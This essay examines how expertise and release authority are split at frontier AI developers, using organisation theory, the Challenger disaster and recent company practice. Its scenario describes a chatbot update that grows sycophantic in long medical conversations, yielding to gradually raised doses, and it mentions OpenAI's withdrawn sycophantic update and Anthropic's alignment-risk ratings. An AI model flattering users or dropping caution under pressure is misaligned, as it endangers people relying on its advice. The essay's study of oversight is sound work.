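# Expertise and decision rights in AI companies: who understands the models and who decides how they are used

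## What the gap between expertise and authority is

At companies that build artificial intelligence, the researchers and engineers who train, test and study a model usually know most about how it behaves, but the executives and the board decide whether outsiders get it, which outsiders, and what for. This gap between expertise and authority can also be called the "competence-authority disjunction". Organisation theorists have argued about it since the 1940s, mostly with government offices, hospitals and ordinary firms in mind. It is acute at frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Each model they build is new, nobody fully understands it, and releasing it can put it in front of millions of people within a day or two.

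Suppose that on a Thursday, a vice-president at a frontier AI developer has to decide whether to release an update to the company's chatbot on Monday, a day before a competitor's launch. The new version beats the old one at mathematics and coding, stays within the limits on every safety test, and was liked by the few thousand users who tried it. But two testers who spent the week talking to it are uneasy. They say that in long conversations about medicines, it starts out careful and ends up agreeing with whatever the user proposes. They can't say how often this happens. They have forty transcripts, of which the vice-president has read two, and a proper test would take three weeks to build.

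Nobody in this room is behaving badly. The testers can't yet quantify what they know and have no right to hold the launch, while the vice-president has that right but can't learn what they know by Monday. The testers may also be wrong. Two worried people picked out the forty transcripts, which may be a poor sample, and the old version may do the same thing. The vice-president will either overrule the people who know the model best or delay a product because of an impression that nobody can check yet.

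### Two grounds of authority

The classic account of authority in large organisations, by the German sociologist Max Weber, treats knowledge and power as belonging together. It appeared in English in 1947 in *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization*. In Weber's pure type of bureaucracy, people obey an office rather than a person. Rules limit the powers of each office, each official answers to the one above, and nobody is bound by an order that exceeds those limits. Officials are appointed for their technical qualifications, certified by an examination or diploma, and their promotion depends on their superiors' judgement. Those with more authority should therefore also be more competent, and Weber could describe bureaucratic administration as "the exercise of control on the basis of knowledge". He thought technical knowledge was the main reason bureaucracy worked better than any other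 way of running a large organisation.

Weber saw that authority at the top of an organization does not always require expertise. Ministers and presidents need no technical qualifications for their posts, and he put the managing director of a large company in the same class, as an official in form only. He thought that, over the long run, a trained permanent official tends to get his way against a Cabinet minister who is not a specialist. But he considered the capitalist entrepreneur the one figure in modern society with some immunity from control by experts' knowledge.

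Talcott Parsons, the American sociologist who edited the translation, thought that Weber had confused authority based on expertise with authority based on office. In a long footnote to his introduction to *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization*, he compared a physician with a corporate treasurer. Patients mostly follow a physician's orders because they believe that the physician knows something they don't and will use it for their benefit. A degree and a licence support that belief, but the physician can't force anyone to comply, so the orders work only as long as the patient consents. A treasurer may sign cheques for enormous sums without being thought any better at signing cheques than the bank clerk who cashes them. The treasurer's authority comes with the office, and would remain even if a subordinate turned out to understand the company's finances better.

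Parsons argued that ability isn't what makes someone a superior, though he accepted that people in high office are often abler than those below them. He added that an executive's ability may be of a different kind from a doctor's or an engineer's. He also observed that professionals who work inside organisations tend not to form the kind of hierarchy Weber described. In universities, and in the professional staffs of hospitals and law firms, he found something closer to a "company of equals", in which formal rank does not reflect large differences in distinction.

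A frontier developer plausibly contains both arrangements. Its research groups are somewhat like a university, while the company around them is a hierarchy with budgets, job titles and the power to dismiss people. The testers in the invented meeting have the physician's kind of authority, and the vice-president has the treasurer's. The testers are in a weaker position than a doctor in one respect, because a patient who ignores medical advice is the one who gets ill, whereas ignoring a tester mostly harms users who were not at the meeting.

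### Advising, deciding, vetoing and carrying out

*Specific and General Knowledge, and Organizational Structure* (Jensen and Meckling, 1992) defines a decision right as the right to decide on an action and to take it. By this definition, a person whose decisions others may ignore does not hold one. Inside a firm, these rights come without ownership. A machine operator, for example, may have the right to run and maintain a machine, but not to sell it and keep the proceeds.

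The same work calls knowledge "specific" when it is hard to pass on to someone else, and counts it as passed on only when the recipient understands it well enough to act. Buying a physics textbook doesn't transfer physics to the buyer, and emailing forty transcripts to a vice-president doesn't transfer what the testers learned from a week with the model. Passing knowledge on is hard partly because nobody knows beforehand which detail will matter. The testers would have to convey hundreds of facts before a launch to be sure of including the crucial one, even if that fact seems easy to state in a sentence after the launch has gone wrong.

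*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes two forms of authority. Formal authority is the recognised right to make a decision, including the right to overrule others on it. Real authority is effective control over what the organisation decides, whoever holds the formal right. Shareholders have formal authority over the board, the board over the top executives, and the executives over the divisions, yet each level often approves what the level below proposes. A superior who knows little about the options, and whose aims are not too far from the subordinate's, does better to accept a recommendation than to risk picking something worse. If the vice-president who formally decides on releases always follows the testers' advice, the testers have real authority over releases.

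A company can also give different stages of a decision to different people. *Separation of Ownership and Control* (Fama and Jensen, 1983) lists four stages: initiation (making proposals), ratification (choosing which to adopt), implementation (carrying them out), and monitoring (measuring the performance of the people involved and rewarding them accordingly). At an AI company, a research or product group typically proposes a release, management ratifies it, and engineers carry it out.

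Advice and vetoes need separate treatment because neither is a stage in this scheme. An adviser supplies information before ratification but holds no decision right, and the person deciding may ignore the advice. A veto is a right to refuse an option but not to choose another. A tester with a veto could keep the update from going out on Monday but couldn't order the company to build a different chatbot. A veto that a more senior person can quickly cancel is hardly more than advice, so "power to stop" is best reserved for cases where someone can halt a release or a use and others in the company cannot simply overrule them. *Who Can Say No?* (2026), a paper on control and accountability at AI companies, does not count recommending a stop, requesting a delay or publishing concerns as stopping anything.

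### How a model reaches its users

The invented meeting comes late in a long process, and the gap is wider at some stages than at others. The details vary by developer, but OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives a fair outline. OpenAI published it after it had to withdraw a ChatGPT update, and it describes the steps the company followed at the time.

The developer first trains a very large neural network on enormous quantities of text and other data. This produces a base model, which can continue a piece of text but makes a poor assistant. Management makes its main decision before training starts, when it approves the money and the computers. During training, researchers watch the model improve and learn early whether the run is going well, but everyone is still partly guessing what the finished product will be able to do.

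Post-training turns the base model into something people can use. Staff first fine-tune it on examples of good answers written by people or existing models. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The signals cover whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it, among other things. Their relative weights shape how the final model behaves, so whoever sets them is deciding what the product will be like. Technical staff usually do this, since few executives could predict what changing a weight would do, so at this stage the people who understand the model are mostly the ones who control it.

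Most of what anyone knows about the finished model comes from testing. OpenAI's staff tested it on fixed sets of questions about mathematics, coding, conversation and personality. Experienced model designers also spent a good deal of time talking to it, in what the company calls "vibe checks", to catch what the automated tests miss. Safety evaluations covered harmful requests and sensitive subjects such as suicide and health. For the most capable models, the company also checked whether the release could help someone carry out a cyberattack or make a biological weapon. It also had people inside and outside the company attack these models to find their failures (red teaming).

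In the spring of 2025, the OpenAI safety evaluations that could block a launch dealt mostly with direct harm by malicious users, while those for hallucination and deception were used more to track progress. OpenAI later said that behaviour problems would also be grounds for blocking a launch. Choosing which tests can block a launch settles much of any later argument before executives meet to discuss it.

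Developers now write much of this up in system cards, which are public reports on a model's tests and risks. The tests for the gravest dangers follow the developer's safety framework, its published rules for testing dangerous capabilities and deciding what to do about them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5, for instance, rated the model's alignment risk, roughly the danger that the model itself acts against what people intend, as very low, though higher than for earlier Sonnet models. In its card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after incidents involving model behaviour in cybersecurity evaluations. A rating like this condenses a great deal of technical work into a word or two that an executive can take in, but tests cannot establish whether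 the risk is low enough to accept.

The company then runs small trials with users. In an A/B test, it gives the new version to a small share of its users and compares it with the old one using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences between answers, and patterns of use. The people who analyse this data learn how ordinary users react, which the testers don't know. These results are also easy to pass on. Jensen and Meckling give quantities as a standard example of knowledge that is easy to transfer, because people can add them up and send them anywhere. Testers' doubts can't be added up in this way. By the time of the meeting, management is therefore likely to have the users' approval as a figure and the testers' doubts as a line in a summary, regardless of which is the better evidence.

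Formal authority applies at sign-off, when management or someone it has authorised decides whether to launch, wait, or launch with more safeguards. OpenAI reported its own decision as "we decided to launch the model", without naming who made it. *Who Can Say No?* argues that if a company deploys a system despite a serious warning and the system causes harm, a named person or body should be responsible for the decision, and that naming "the organisation" is not enough.

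Engineers do most of the work of releasing a model, and the company learns things from the release that it couldn't learn at any earlier step, because users do things that testers didn't think of. OpenAI conceded that real-world use helps it spot subtler changes, such as changes in tone and style. Management can withdraw the model as long as the company runs it on its own computers.

### Release, use and the pace of research

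A release decision settles whether, when and with what safeguards a developer makes a model or feature available. A use decision settles which customers may use a model and for which purposes. Developers often make both decisions together. In April 2026 Anthropic decided against making its Claude Mythos Preview model generally available, because its capabilities had grown so much, and instead gave it to a limited set of partners for defensive cybersecurity. Withholding the model from the public was a release decision, while choosing the partners and the purpose was a use decision.

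Judging what a model can do and deciding how it should be used require different knowledge. Testers can find out whether a model can help an amateur break into a bank's computers. Deciding whether an army or an insurer should be a customer also requires knowledge of law, politics, morals and the customer's intentions, and a week spent with the model teaches little about these. *Final Authority in AI Governance* (2026) draws a similar line between the authority of developers and that of the businesses that use their models. It concedes that a developer may see a jump in capability, or signs of misuse, that no customer could observe in time, and that this justifies strong authority over access and release. It denies that this authority extends to what a business does with the model in its ordinary work. The paper's argument concerns relations between companies, but the same reasoning applies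 within a company, where a good claim to decide on releases does not by itself establish a claim to decide on uses.

Decisions about the pace of research cover how much computing power goes into the next model, how soon its training starts, and whether to train it at all. Companies usually make these decisions gradually, through budgets, hiring and guesses about competitors, rather than in a single meeting about one product. A company could give its testers a veto over every release and still leave them no say in how fast it builds the next model.

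There are four competing views of what to do about the gap. The first, based on Jensen and Meckling, is that the people with the knowledge should decide, because specific knowledge is hard to transfer and decision rights can be moved to them instead. The second, based on Aghion and Tirole, is that the experts already have the real say, because managers who cannot judge a model will mostly approve what their technical staff recommend. The third, which builds on Fama and Jensen, is that management should decide, because the people who propose and build something should not also approve it. The fourth is that someone needs a protected power to call a halt. *Who Can Say No?* argues for this using the example of a rocket launch countdown, in which every station answers in turn and a single "no-go" holds the launch.

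## The case for giving the decision to those who know

In *Modern Organization* (1961), the American political scientist Victor Thompson argued that as science and technology developed, superiors lost the ability to command in one field after another but kept the right to do so. He expected technical progress to keep widening this gap between expertise and authority. An owner who had come up through the workshop could judge most of the work by looking at it, but the head of a department of chemists, programmers and lawyers can't, because each of them knows things the head never learned.

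*The Changing Nature of Work* (1999), a National Research Council review of American occupations, explains why scientists specialize. As a discipline's knowledge grows more complex, scientists find it hard to remain generalists. A generalist may still be good at screening problems, but specialists are better at advancing the field. Scientists therefore divide the field into ever narrower parts and need one another to finish anything broad.

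Thompson expected conflict to follow, because superiors who can't do their subordinates' work still have to answer for the results, which makes them insecure. He coined the word "bureaupathic" for the behaviour this insecurity causes, a growing desire for rules and rituals that gets in the way of the work. An AI developer might, for example, require a release form with thirty boxes, and testers could truthfully tick them all while still thinking the model isn't ready. Thompson wanted organisations to give specialists more influence, and he blamed the delay on culture, since specialisation was advancing faster than people's ideas of authority.

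A cultural lag would explain why bosses still decide, but it doesn't show that organisations lose much as a result. Economists have tried to identify what they lose.

### Moving the knowledge or moving the right

The argument began as a case against central planning of whole economies, in Friedrich Hayek's *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945). Hayek wrote that finding the best use of resources would be a problem of pure logic if planners had all the facts, but nobody does. Many of the facts concern "the particular circumstances of time and place", and only the people on the spot know them. One of his examples is a shipper who earns a living from the half-empty journeys of tramp steamers. An official could add up the empty space in the whole fleet, but, as Jensen and Meckling later pointed out, the total would leave out where the ships are and when they sail, which is what makes the knowledge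 useful. Hayek concluded that the people who know the circumstances must make the decisions.

Hayek qualified his argument by granting that a body of well-chosen experts may be best placed to command scientific knowledge, though somebody still has to choose the experts. He also thought that the "man on the spot" knows too little about the rest of the economy to decide well alone. In a market, prices supply the missing information. When tin becomes scarce, its price rises and people use less of it without having to know why. But a company has no such internal prices from which a tester could learn how much a week's delay hurts the sales department, or the sales department could learn how much a harmful answer hurts a user.

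Jensen and Meckling applied Hayek's argument to the firm. Decisions go better when the person who makes them also has the relevant knowledge. A company can arrange this by giving the decision-maker the knowledge or by giving the decision right to someone who already has it. They thought researchers and designers of information systems had given the first method plenty of attention and the second very little. In markets, decision rights routinely move to people with the relevant knowledge, because the person who can make the most of an asset will usually pay the most for it. Employees can't buy the right to decide on a release, so management has to assign it.

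Which method is better depends on how hard the knowledge is to transfer. Jensen and Meckling classed scientific knowledge as hard to transfer because it takes people a long time to learn, even though a scientific law applies everywhere. They also described "assembled" knowledge, which people build up from many particular cases through statistics or experience. A good model tester has scientific knowledge from training in machine learning, an assembled sense of what is normal from testing earlier models, and familiarity with the current model's quirks.

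### What a one-page summary loses

Suppose the two uneasy testers in the invented launch meeting write a single page about how agreeable the new version becomes in long conversations about medicines. The page is accurate, but the testers also know that the problem usually starts after about fifteen exchanges, and sooner if the user claims to be a nurse. They know that the model refuses a direct request for a dangerous dose but gives in when the user raises the dose gradually. They suspect that three of their forty transcripts are flukes, and they remember a dozen attacks that failed.

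Adding a number wouldn't help much. A count of forty bad conversations would include both one in which the model agreed that a cough syrup tastes horrible and one in which it agreed to doubling a dose of heart medicine. Hayek complained that statistics group together things that differ in the respects that matter for the decision. The testers picked up this detail during their ordinary work, so it cost the company almost nothing.

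The vice-president could spend Friday afternoon using the model with the testers. This is easier than with most technologies, since anyone can talk to a chatbot. But an afternoon allows only a few long conversations, and the vice-president has other products to think about. The company could instead let the head of testing decide, which would remove the need to convince anybody by Monday. The head of testing would, however, need to know what the competitor is launching, what the company has promised its customers, and whether a limit on long conversations would make the update safe enough.

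Jensen and Meckling say that specific knowledge exists at every level of a company, and that the chief executive may well have the best knowledge of its strategic position. They describe bringing a new product to market as an especially hard case, because it draws on knowledge that people in research, manufacturing and marketing hold separately. Deciding whether to release an AI model is much the same. The advice to let those who know decide is much less clear when the relevant knowledge is split evenly among five people than when one person has nearly all of it.

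### How far down the decision should go

Jensen and Meckling argue that the person who knows best shouldn't always decide, because a firm has to weigh two costs. The first is the cost of poor information, which includes both gathering knowledge and the mistakes people make without it. The second is the cost of differing aims, which arises because employees want things for themselves that the chief executive doesn't want. Both costs depend on how many levels separate the person who decides from the chief executive, and the best level for the decision is the one at which their total is lowest.

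They assume that *I* is high at the top and falls to its lowest point at the level where the specific knowledge is. *A* is zero at the top, because the chief executive's own aims are the standard, and it rises faster and faster further down. Some invented figures show how this works:

| Who decides | Levels down | Cost of poor information | Cost of differing aims | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chief executive | 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
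| Vice-president | 1 | 60 | 5 | 65 |
| Head of testing | 2 | 35 | 15 | 50 |
| Team leader | 3 | 20 | 35 | 55 |
| Tester | 4 | 15 | 65 | 80 |

The tester knows most, but the head of testing is the better person to decide. This follows from the assumptions, not the particular figures. If *d* can vary smoothly, the total is lowest where the saving from better information equals the extra cost of differing aims, or −*I*′(*d*) = *A*′(*d*). At the tester's level *I* has stopped falling, so *I*′ is zero, while *A* is still rising. Moving the decision right up slightly therefore reduces the total. Real companies have only a few levels, so the tester's may sometimes be the best one available, but the theory doesn't support giving every decision to whoever knows most about it.

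The best level for making a decision can also change. Jensen and Meckling expect technology that makes it easier to send knowledge upwards to favour centralisation. They expect the same of regulation, because headquarters deals with the regulator. By this reasoning, a developer with good automatic tests for a fault can make the decision at a higher level than one whose testers have only just noticed it.

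In the second column of costs, Jensen and Meckling measure differing aims against what the chief executive wants, and they explicitly assume that the chief executive's own aims create no such cost. A tester who holds back a profitable update to protect users could therefore count as a cost. Jensen and Meckling do recognise that markets control decisions badly when the harm falls on outsiders, and they give pollution as an example. If an unsafe model mostly harms people outside the company, then for the public the cost of differing aims isn't zero even when the chief executive decides, and the case for moving the decision down is stronger than it appears from the table.

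### Technicians and flight decks

Researchers who watched technical people at work found much of what Thompson had described. Stephen Barley's *What Do Technicians Do?* (1993) places technicians where a production process meets the materials it depends on. Some act as a buffer between those materials and the professionals who are supposed to have mastered them. For example, a scientist may work from readings that a technician took with an instrument that is difficult to operate, without ever touching the instrument. Barley found that technicians need contextual knowledge of their field of work as well as formal knowledge.

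Barley (1996), in *Technicians in the Workplace*, drew on ethnographies, studies in which researchers spend long periods among the people they describe. He found evidence in them that difficulties arise when organisations employ technicians without appreciating what their work involves. His explanation was that expertise is increasingly divided horizontally, among colleagues who know different things. Superiors therefore no longer know everything their subordinates know, although the logic of a hierarchy requires them to. He was more tentative about the effect on authority, supposing only that authority based on expertise and authority based on position might coincide less often. Burton, Cohen and Lounsbury (2016), in *Bringing Jobs Back In*, quote the passage and doubt that expertise can always act as a counterweight to hierarchy, given the growing influence of markets and finance on how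 companies run. The ethnographies can show that managers misunderstand technicians, but not how much better a company would do if the technicians decided.

Some organisations let expertise override rank. In *Managing the Unexpected* (2001), Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe wrote about "high-reliability organisations", such as aircraft carriers and nuclear power stations, which do dangerous work with very few serious accidents. One habit they found was "deference to expertise". The chain of command makes the decisions in quiet periods, but when something goes wrong, the decision passes to the person who knows most about the problem, regardless of rank, and passes back afterwards. Researchers who had spent time on American carriers in the 1980s reported that even the most junior sailor on the flight deck could suspend flying on seeing a danger, without asking a superior.

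The carrier example is closer to what an AI developer would need than anything in Hayek, since a carrier is a single organisation with a strict hierarchy. But the researchers picked organisations that seldom failed, so they couldn't tell whether others with the same practice had failed anyway. Deck crews also repeat the same operations thousands of times and find out within seconds whether a call was right, whereas testers get a new model every few months. It is unclear whether testers know a model as well as a deck crew knows its deck.

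### The Challenger launch

People who want experts to have the final say often cite the space shuttle Challenger, which NASA launched on 28 January 1986. The contractor Morton Thiokol built the shuttle's two solid-fuel boosters in segments, with rubber O-rings to keep hot gas from escaping through the joints. Thiokol's engineers had found these seals damaged after earlier flights. In the summer of 1985 one of the engineers, Roger Boisjoly, sent a memo to Bob Lund, the company's vice-president of engineering, warning that a shuttle would explode if nobody dealt with the problem.

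The spaceflight writer Amy Shira Teitel recounts that Thiokol's engineers explained their concerns to NASA managers in a teleconference about twelve hours before the launch, with the temperature due to fall to 20°F (−7°C) overnight. They feared that cold rubber would be too stiff to seal the joints in time. Boisjoly and his colleagues had already convinced Lund, according to the Online Ethics Center. Thiokol advised against launching below 53°F (12°C), the lowest temperature in its experience.

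NASA's managers did not accept this. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, said in testimony included in the Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* (1986) that the data did not prove that temperature could cause the seals to fail, but that some of it pointed in the wrong direction and the forecast was far outside the company's experience. NASA asked for a reassessment, and the Thiokol staff in Utah left the line to talk among themselves. Boisjoly and another engineer, Arnie Thompson, went through their case again. Jerald Mason, the most senior manager in the room, then told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. The four managers decided in favour of launching without giving the engineers a vote, and Thiokol told NASA that it now recommended going ahead.

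Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off the next morning, killing all seven people on board. The Rogers Commission traced the accident to the seals in a joint of the right-hand booster. It also found the launch decision flawed. The officials who made it did not know about the recent trouble with the O-rings, Thiokol's original written advice, or the engineers' continued opposition after their managers changed sides. Teitel reports that the flight-readiness documents didn't mention the O-ring problem at all. The commission thought it highly unlikely that these officials would have launched if they had known all the facts.

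That last judgement supports passing the engineers' knowledge up to the people who decide. If the commission was right, NASA's top officials could have kept the decision and made it correctly, as long as somebody had told them what the engineers knew. The meeting in Utah is better evidence for moving the right to decide down to the engineers. Thiokol's managers heard the engineers' case directly, from people they had worked with for years, and still overruled them. If Boisjoly had held the right to decide, Challenger would not have flown that morning. Lund had agreed with the engineers until his superiors asked him to think like a manager, so a company can't solve the problem just by promoting an engineer to vice-president.

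The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, found the same division in NASA's estimates of risk. In an appendix to the report, he wrote that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle and its crew ranged from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000. The higher figures came from working engineers and the very low ones from management. He pointed out that at 1 in 100,000, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one. NASA lost two in 135 flights before retiring the shuttle in 2011. If every flight carried the same independent risk, the probability of two or more losses in 135 flights would be about 39% on the engineers' figure and slightly less than one in a million on the managers'. Two accidents are too few to show that 1 in 100 was exactly right, but the managers were wrong by a factor of hundreds or more. Feynman could not tell whether the managers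 believed their figure or gave it only to reassure others, in which case better communication would not have helped.

### When the experts accept the risk too

The sociologist Diane Vaughan spent years studying the records and interviews, and in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) she showed that the engineers, too, had come to accept damaged O-rings as a normal part of flying. Her finding complicates the account given so far, of knowledgeable engineers and ignorant or reckless managers.

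Engineers at Thiokol and NASA came to accept damage to the space shuttle's seals gradually. The designers had not expected hot gas to damage the seals, but from the second flight, in 1981, it sometimes did. The engineers investigated, concluded that the seal still had a margin of safety, and recommended flying again. After the shuttle returned safely, they expected that much damage on later flights. When they later saw worse damage, they analysed it and again recommended flying. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the "normalisation of deviance". She found that the managers had mostly followed NASA's rules, and that many of them were engineers by training.

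This also helps explain the teleconference. The engineers were asking NASA to reject a risk that they themselves had accepted in formal reviews, and their data didn't clearly support the change. They had seen hot gas get past the seals on the coldest flight, but also on one of the warmest. Boisjoly couldn't quantify the danger when asked. The managers were holding the engineers to the standard of proof that both groups normally used.

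The case for letting the engineers decide that night holds despite Vaughan's finding, because they were right and the authority to decide would have saved seven lives. But giving them that authority years earlier would not have kept the shuttle on the ground, since they had recommended flying for years. The engineers and managers had drawn the same mistaken conclusion from the same run of safe landings, so moving the decision up or down the hierarchy would not have corrected it. Testers at an AI developer could make the same mistake. If five versions of a chatbot have flattered their users and nothing terrible has followed, the testers may stop reporting flattery in the sixth.

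### Who controls the expert

Jensen and Meckling also acknowledge that whoever receives a decision right may use it for their own ends. Testers who own shares in the company may want the launch to go ahead, while others may refuse to approve anything that could put their names in an accident report. Some may want more time because they find the problem interesting. An adviser with similar motives can slant the advice, as economists have since modelled formally, but a tester with the right to decide doesn't need to persuade anyone.

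Jensen and Meckling therefore say that a company also needs a control system, which measures how well people use their decision rights and rewards or punishes them accordingly. Fixed rules are the crudest kind of control. A rule against releasing any model that scores below 90 on some test will block good releases along with bad ones, because the people who wrote it didn't know what a tester would know when the decision is made.

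Measuring performance is difficult too, because a company that holds back a model doesn't find out what would have happened if it had released it. It may therefore be unable to tell a tester who prevented a disaster from one who wasted three weeks. Testers will tend to approve too much if the company rewards them for launches, and too little if it only punishes them for accidents. Jensen and Meckling warn that employees soon discover when a company rewards something other than what it says it wants. They list profit-sharing and share options among the ways to bring employees' interests closer to the company's, but these would give a tester who is worried about users a personal stake in the launch.

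Someone also has to run the control system. If management does, it will judge the testers' decisions without the knowledge that justified giving testers those decisions. Jensen and Meckling accept that when people lower in an organization have the knowledge needed to judge performance, they should do some of the judging. Some testers would then evaluate other testers' release decisions.

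## The case that technical staff already have the real say

Handing decisions to technical staff makes sense only if they aren't already making them. An executive who signs every release may be approving whatever the researchers propose, much as Weber thought a Cabinet minister tends, over the years, to do what the trained officials want. Aghion and Tirole developed a model of when this should hold. If it holds at companies like OpenAI, the gap between expertise and authority is narrower than the organisation chart suggests.

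### An executive who can't judge the options

Aghion and Tirole imagine a superior and a subordinate, here an executive and an expert, who must choose one of several projects, or none. At first all the projects look alike. At least one would be a disaster for the executive and at least one for the expert, so neither wants to pick blindly. Both try to find out what the projects are worth. The executive learns all the payoffs with probability *E* and otherwise learns nothing, and the expert does so with probability *e*. Either can raise their own probability by working harder, but each further increase takes more effort than the last.

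Suppose the executive keeps formal authority. If she learns the payoffs, she picks the option she prefers, whatever the expert recommends. If only the expert learns them, he proposes the option he prefers, and she approves it because doing nothing earns her nothing and a random choice might ruin her. If neither learns them, they do nothing. The expert therefore has real authority with probability (1 − *E*)*e*, where *E* is the executive's chance of learning the payoffs and *e* is the expert's. If *E* is 0.2 and *e* is 0.9, the expert effectively decides 72% of the time (0.8 × 0.9), although the executive formally approves every decision.

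She approves the expert's proposals because their aims overlap. If her own favourite project would earn her a profit of *B*, congruence, written α, is the share of *B* she can expect from the expert's favourite. In the simplest case, only two projects are serious options, one worth *B* to her and the other worth nothing, and α is the chance that they both prefer the same one.

Aghion and Tirole assume that the expert's preferred option never loses the executive money, which is a strong assumption for an AI model that might harm its users. They relax it in a footnote, where an executive who knows that one of the plausible-looking options would hurt her can refuse to approve anything until the expert produces evidence that rules it out. A test that a chatbot must pass before launch works the same way, and the executive can insist on it without understanding the chatbot.

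It also matters who counts as the expert, which in the theory is the person who investigates and brings a proposal. In the invented launch meeting, the product team proposes going ahead on Monday, while the two uneasy testers ask for three weeks. A vice-president who understands too little and approves the product team's plan gives that team real authority and the testers none. So technical staff could have the real say as a group while the safety researchers among them had very little.

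*Behavioural feasible set* (2026), a paper on AI in management decisions, applies Aghion and Tirole's distinction between formal and real authority to software, arguing that a system that draws up the options and frames the trade-offs can acquire real authority even if managers still sign off. At a developer whose staff use AI to sort through test transcripts, some of the testers' influence may already have passed to the AI.

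### When it pays to let go

The executive could also give the expert formal authority, so that she can no longer overrule him. Before subtracting the cost of her own effort, her expected payoffs are:

- if she keeps authority, *EB* + (1 − *E*)*e*α*B*
- if she delegates, *e*α*B* + (1 − *e*)*EB*

In the first case, she gets her favourite project whenever she is informed, and the expert's favourite when only he is informed. In the second, the expert gets his favourite whenever he is informed, and follows her suggestion when only she is informed.

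This example assumes that *B* = 1 and that *E* = 0.2 under both arrangements. The expert's probability of learning the payoffs is 0.9 while the executive keeps authority. The table shows the executive's payoff if delegation leaves that probability unchanged and if it motivates the expert to raise it to 0.98.

| Congruence (α) | Executive keeps authority, *e* = 0.9 | Delegates, *e* still 0.9 | Delegates, *e* rises to 0.98 |
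|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.632 | 0.560 | 0.592 |
| 0.9 | 0.848 | 0.830 | 0.886 |

If the expert works no harder, delegating always leaves her worse off by *Ee*(1 − α)*B*, because the right to overrule him matters only when both of them know the payoffs and they disagree. Extra effort from him can make up for this loss. On these figures, she does better to delegate when the congruence α is 0.9 but not when it is 0.6, and the two arrangements are equally good for her at about 0.75.

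Why would the expert work harder? Under an executive who can overrule him, some of his research goes to waste, since whenever she is informed his findings make no difference. Aghion and Tirole contrast this with ordinary supervision. A boss who knows what embezzlement looks like gets more honest employees by watching them more closely. But when nobody knows beforehand what the right answer is, a boss who looks into everything gets employees who look into less. (In the full model she also investigates less once she has delegated. In this example that would cost her at most 0.004, and would save her some effort.)

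The jump from 0.9 to 0.98 is invented, and real testers may not respond this way. Many presumably test as hard as they can already, because they worry about the result or enjoy breaking things. Delegation would add little to their effort, so the middle column of the table applies to them. Aghion and Tirole's case is closer to that of a team that stopped looking for faults because management ignored the last five it found.

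They also work out which decisions a superior should delegate when the aim is to keep employees content rather than to make them work harder. She should delegate those that matter little to her and a lot to the employee, and keep those where she can't trust the employee's preferences, such as decisions that affect other divisions or the company's image. A release decision matters greatly to management and affects the whole company, which usually isn't true of a choice between two training experiments. The theory therefore predicts roughly what one finds at AI developers, where top management has formal authority over releases and the staff below have a lot of latitude in how to build the models.

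### What experts keep to themselves

An expert's real authority depends on the executive's ignorance, so the expert has a reason to preserve that ignorance. Aghion and Tirole ask whether an expert would share private information that would make the executive's own investigation easier, such as which projects are worth looking at.

If the expert explains the options to the executive, she becomes more likely to learn the payoffs and choose for herself. He gets *b* from his favourite project and can expect a share β of that from hers. When she is informed, he expects β*b*. When she isn't, he gets his way if he has learned the payoffs, which has probability *e*, so he expects *eb*. He therefore gains from informing her only if β is greater than *e*, and he has less to gain the better he understands the options himself. An expert with *e* = 0.9 would help only an executive whose favourite gave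 him more than 90% of what his own would.

Giving the expert formal authority removes this motive. He then loses nothing by informing his boss, because she chooses only when he has no idea what to do. So when a boss and her staff have sharply different aims, she may learn more from them after giving up the right to overrule them. The opposite can happen if their aims are close, because an expert who already knows the answer and has the authority to act on it may not bother to brief anyone.

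The testers in the launch meeting don't fit this picture well, because they want the vice-president to know everything and can't get it across in time. But suppose a research team wants to train a larger model and has noticed an odd result in the last one. The result might mean nothing, and a curious executive might hold up the budget for a month. Without lying, the team can leave it out of the slides until they have examined it properly, which may be after the training run has started. Aghion and Tirole's result gives management a reason to doubt a quiet research team as well as to trust it.

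### Busy executives and short deadlines

Aghion and Tirole list several circumstances that increase subordinates' real authority while the boss keeps formal authority. The simplest is overload. An executive with more subordinates has less attention for each and must approve more on trust. In their model, the best-run firm overloads its boss, meaning that one more subordinate would lower profit if everyone kept working as before. The overload is useful because it makes her promise not to interfere believable, whereas nobody would believe that promise from a boss with free time.

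OpenAI's top executives are busy, and someone in chief executive Sam Altman's position can hardly form an independent view of each model. The company had about 4,500 employees in July 2026, according to Palazzolo's organisation chart *OpenAI* (2026). In March, Altman gave up direct oversight of the safety and security teams to concentrate on raising capital, supply chains and data centres, the technology news site The Information reported.

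But when a chief executive is too busy to use real authority, it may pass to knowledgeable executives in between rather than all the way down to the testers. Palazzolo describes Greg Brockman, an OpenAI co-founder, as spending most of his time writing code. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) reports that a month later he was getting more involved at every level of the company and meeting more of its teams. In the model's terms, *E* is much higher for an executive like this than for the head of a car company who has never designed an engine. Technically trained managers may be making up their own minds even when, from outside, experts seem to be steering an ignorant management.

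Deadlines have a similar effect to overload. Suppose the executive can start investigating only once the proposal arrives, and every day she spends on it is a day without sales. If the product will soon be obsolete, there is little time left to profit from a better choice. Say she has a 2% chance per day of working out the payoffs, and ignore interest. If the product will last 300 days, she should approve the proposal unread only if congruence is above about 0.86. If it will last 30 days, the threshold falls to 0.375.

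Frontier developers work much closer to the short end of that range than most manufacturers do. In a memo announcing a reorganisation in July 2026, OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, told staff that the company was training models much faster and that "release cycles have come down greatly". *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss Who Does Not Report to Safety*, in the newsletter aidatumpoint, singled out that sentence as the one to read carefully. An executive under time pressure is more likely to approve whatever her staff propose, and they usually propose a launch. Those who want to wait are asking for time, which she has little of. Urgency therefore gives more real authority to those who build and ship the model, and probably less to those who test it.

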